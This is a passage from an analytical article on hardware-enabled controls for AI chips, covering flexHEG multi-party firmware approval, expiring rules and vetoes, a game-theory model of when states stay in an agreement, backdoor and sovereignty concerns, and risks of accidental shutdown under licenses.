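The privacy depends on a rule that the chip can check by itself. If "safe" is too vague for that, people have to look at the records. The same paper suggests that an inspector could read them in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember, or that an AI agent could read them and report only its conclusion.

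Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if the regulator keeps changing the question. Suppose a company wants to hide how much computation it used to train a model. The regulator asks whether the total is above the midpoint of the possible range, then does the same with the half that remains. Ten answers narrow the range by a factor of 1,024. A private design therefore needs limits on the questions as well as the answers.

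The guarantee processor still has access to everything, including a model's weights, so a hidden flaw in it could leak them. Software that only signs location pings doesn't need to read the weights. Content checks can disclose less than simpler controls when they work properly, but they expose more if someone compromises them.

### Three signatures out of five

FlexHEG protects against abusive rules mainly by requiring several parties to approve each update. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, the processor stores the public keys of *n* parties and accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of them have signed it.

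Suppose there are five governments, A to E, and any three can approve an update. A, B and C sign one. The processor ignores unknown signers and counts each government only once. After the third valid signature, it accepts the update, even if D and E object.

If an update needs signatures from three of five governments (*k* of *n*), blocking it takes three refusals, or *n* − *k* + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, but two refusals would still leave three governments able to sign. No government can impose a rule alone, and a thief would need to steal three keys. But governments A, B and C can impose a rule that harms D. Petrie and Aarne also allow updates to change who approves later ones, so unless the design prevents it, the same three governments could remove D and E as approvers.

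Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for this reason. Their basic design requires every approver to sign a new rule. The drawback is that the approver least worried about a risk decides whether there will be a rule against it, and a larger group is likely to include someone even less worried.

### Expiring rules and vetoes

FlexHEG updates would expire after, say, three months, so that owners couldn't keep avoiding stricter rules. If the governments couldn't agree on the next update, every chip could lock. A government that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign an update to disable everyone else's.

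To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current rules, but it is difficult to choose how many. If one signature is enough, a government can agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centers. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two, then two of them can threaten a shutdown to extract concessions from the third. The signing devices might prevent secret extensions by numbering everything they sign, but nobody has worked out the details.

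Some people might welcome the veto, because advanced AI development could then continue only with the consent of every major power. Aarne and Petrie think this is most feasible if chips that serve existing models can keep running when the rules expire.

The proposal includes a fallback ruleset, described as a kind of bill of rights. It would permanently allow any computation on small clusters with slow outside connections, as well as approved uses such as running a model that authorities consider safe. A government could then refuse a new rule without losing all use of its chips.

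The same permanence makes the fallback risky. Nobody can force owners to install a fix if it contains a security flaw, and an approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous fallback would undermine the other rules, while a very strict one would be almost worthless. They think the first flexHEGs probably won't have a fallback.

Limiting the content of future rules would be harder still. A ban on updates that add a "backdoor" requires a formal definition of a backdoor, which raises the specification problem again. Making updates optional is easier, because owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But then nobody could tighten the rules after discovering a new danger.

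### When a state would stay in the agreement

A government that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing them without flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when two rival powers would prefer to stay. Each side values continued cooperation at 1. Three other numbers determine whether it pays to cheat:

- *w* is the value of winning an AI race, compared with cooperation.
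- *d* is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe.
- *p* is the probability that the side that cheats first wins, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating is therefore worth *w* × (1 − *d*) × *p* on average, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has at least a 74% chance of winning. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. The result is sensitive to how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough to make cheating attractive, unless the risk of catastrophe is also higher.

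Hardware mainly affects *p*. Fast detection keeps *p* close to 50%, but a secret way around enforced rules could raise it much higher. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie usually prefer agreements in which chips only report.

A country that is ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning and the other values are the same as before, racing is worth 1.08, slightly more than cooperating. It would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

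Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model treats cheating as all or nothing and assumes any detected violation ends the agreement. They also say it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%, so cheating would be somewhat more tempting.

The model also implies that if the risk of catastrophe were high enough, cheating would not be justified however likely a side was to win. The paper gives that threshold as 1/*w*, but its inequality yields 1 − 1/*w*, or one-third in the main example. The paper calls this implication unrealistic because a side that was certain to win could slow down and reduce the risk. The model helps show what makes an agreement fragile, but its inputs are guesses about what governments believe.

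### Backdoors

Opponents of built-in controls often bring up the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government access to its keys. Privacy advocates and security experts objected that others could exploit the same access, and the government abandoned it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, sees striking parallels between the Clipper chip and the Chip Security Act, and warns that location-reporting chips would give attackers another way in.

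CAIS Action Fund replies that location software can't read a customer's data or change how a chip performs, and that companies would control it. That is a good answer for location checks, although any added software can have bugs. The same answer doesn't work for a license or a flexHEG that enforces rules, because both are partly meant to stop the chip.

For those controls, Aarne and Petrie rely on public designs and mutual suspicion. Two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors gave different outputs. This would make a deliberate backdoor hard to use, but Rohlf also worries about accidental flaws. An adversary who had the chips would have no reason to install a fix. Expiring firmware could force the adversary to update, unless the flaw also let the adversary skip the expiry check.

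### Lost sales and sovereignty

CSIS estimates that the servers for location checks would cost only $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and says chipmakers worry more about losing customers' trust. It expects some buyers to look for suppliers in countries such as France or Israel, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns about US control through software. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor, so the episode suggests that suspicion alone can disturb a market.

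The CAIS Action Fund argues that verification would increase sales by reducing the US's need for region-wide export bans. Buyers also have limited alternatives. Transformer reported in 2025 that Huawei and other Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale. Both points are stronger for location checks than for licenses, since a customer may accept a chip that can be located but not one that can be switched off.

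FlexHEG addresses concerns about sovereignty by sharing control among several countries. This could help in a treaty, but not under US export controls if the US alone sets the rules. Even for a treaty, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that governments could see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty, which is one of its reasons for considering chips that only verify.

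### Accidental shutdown

A control that can stop a chip can also stop it by mistake. CSIS points out that many data centers have little or no internet access and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing reply often doesn't indicate a problem. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would let isolated sites use audits instead. Under a reporting system, a missing reply leads to a question or a visit, whereas under an automatic cutoff, honest customers would lose the use of their chips.

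Licenses have a similar weakness if the issuer's systems fail. Suppose chips use week-long licenses that expire at evenly spread times, and owners renew them at the last moment. A three-day outage would stop 43% of the chips. If owners renewed three days early, none would stop, but a company that the regulator wanted to shut down could keep running its chips for up to ten days instead of seven.
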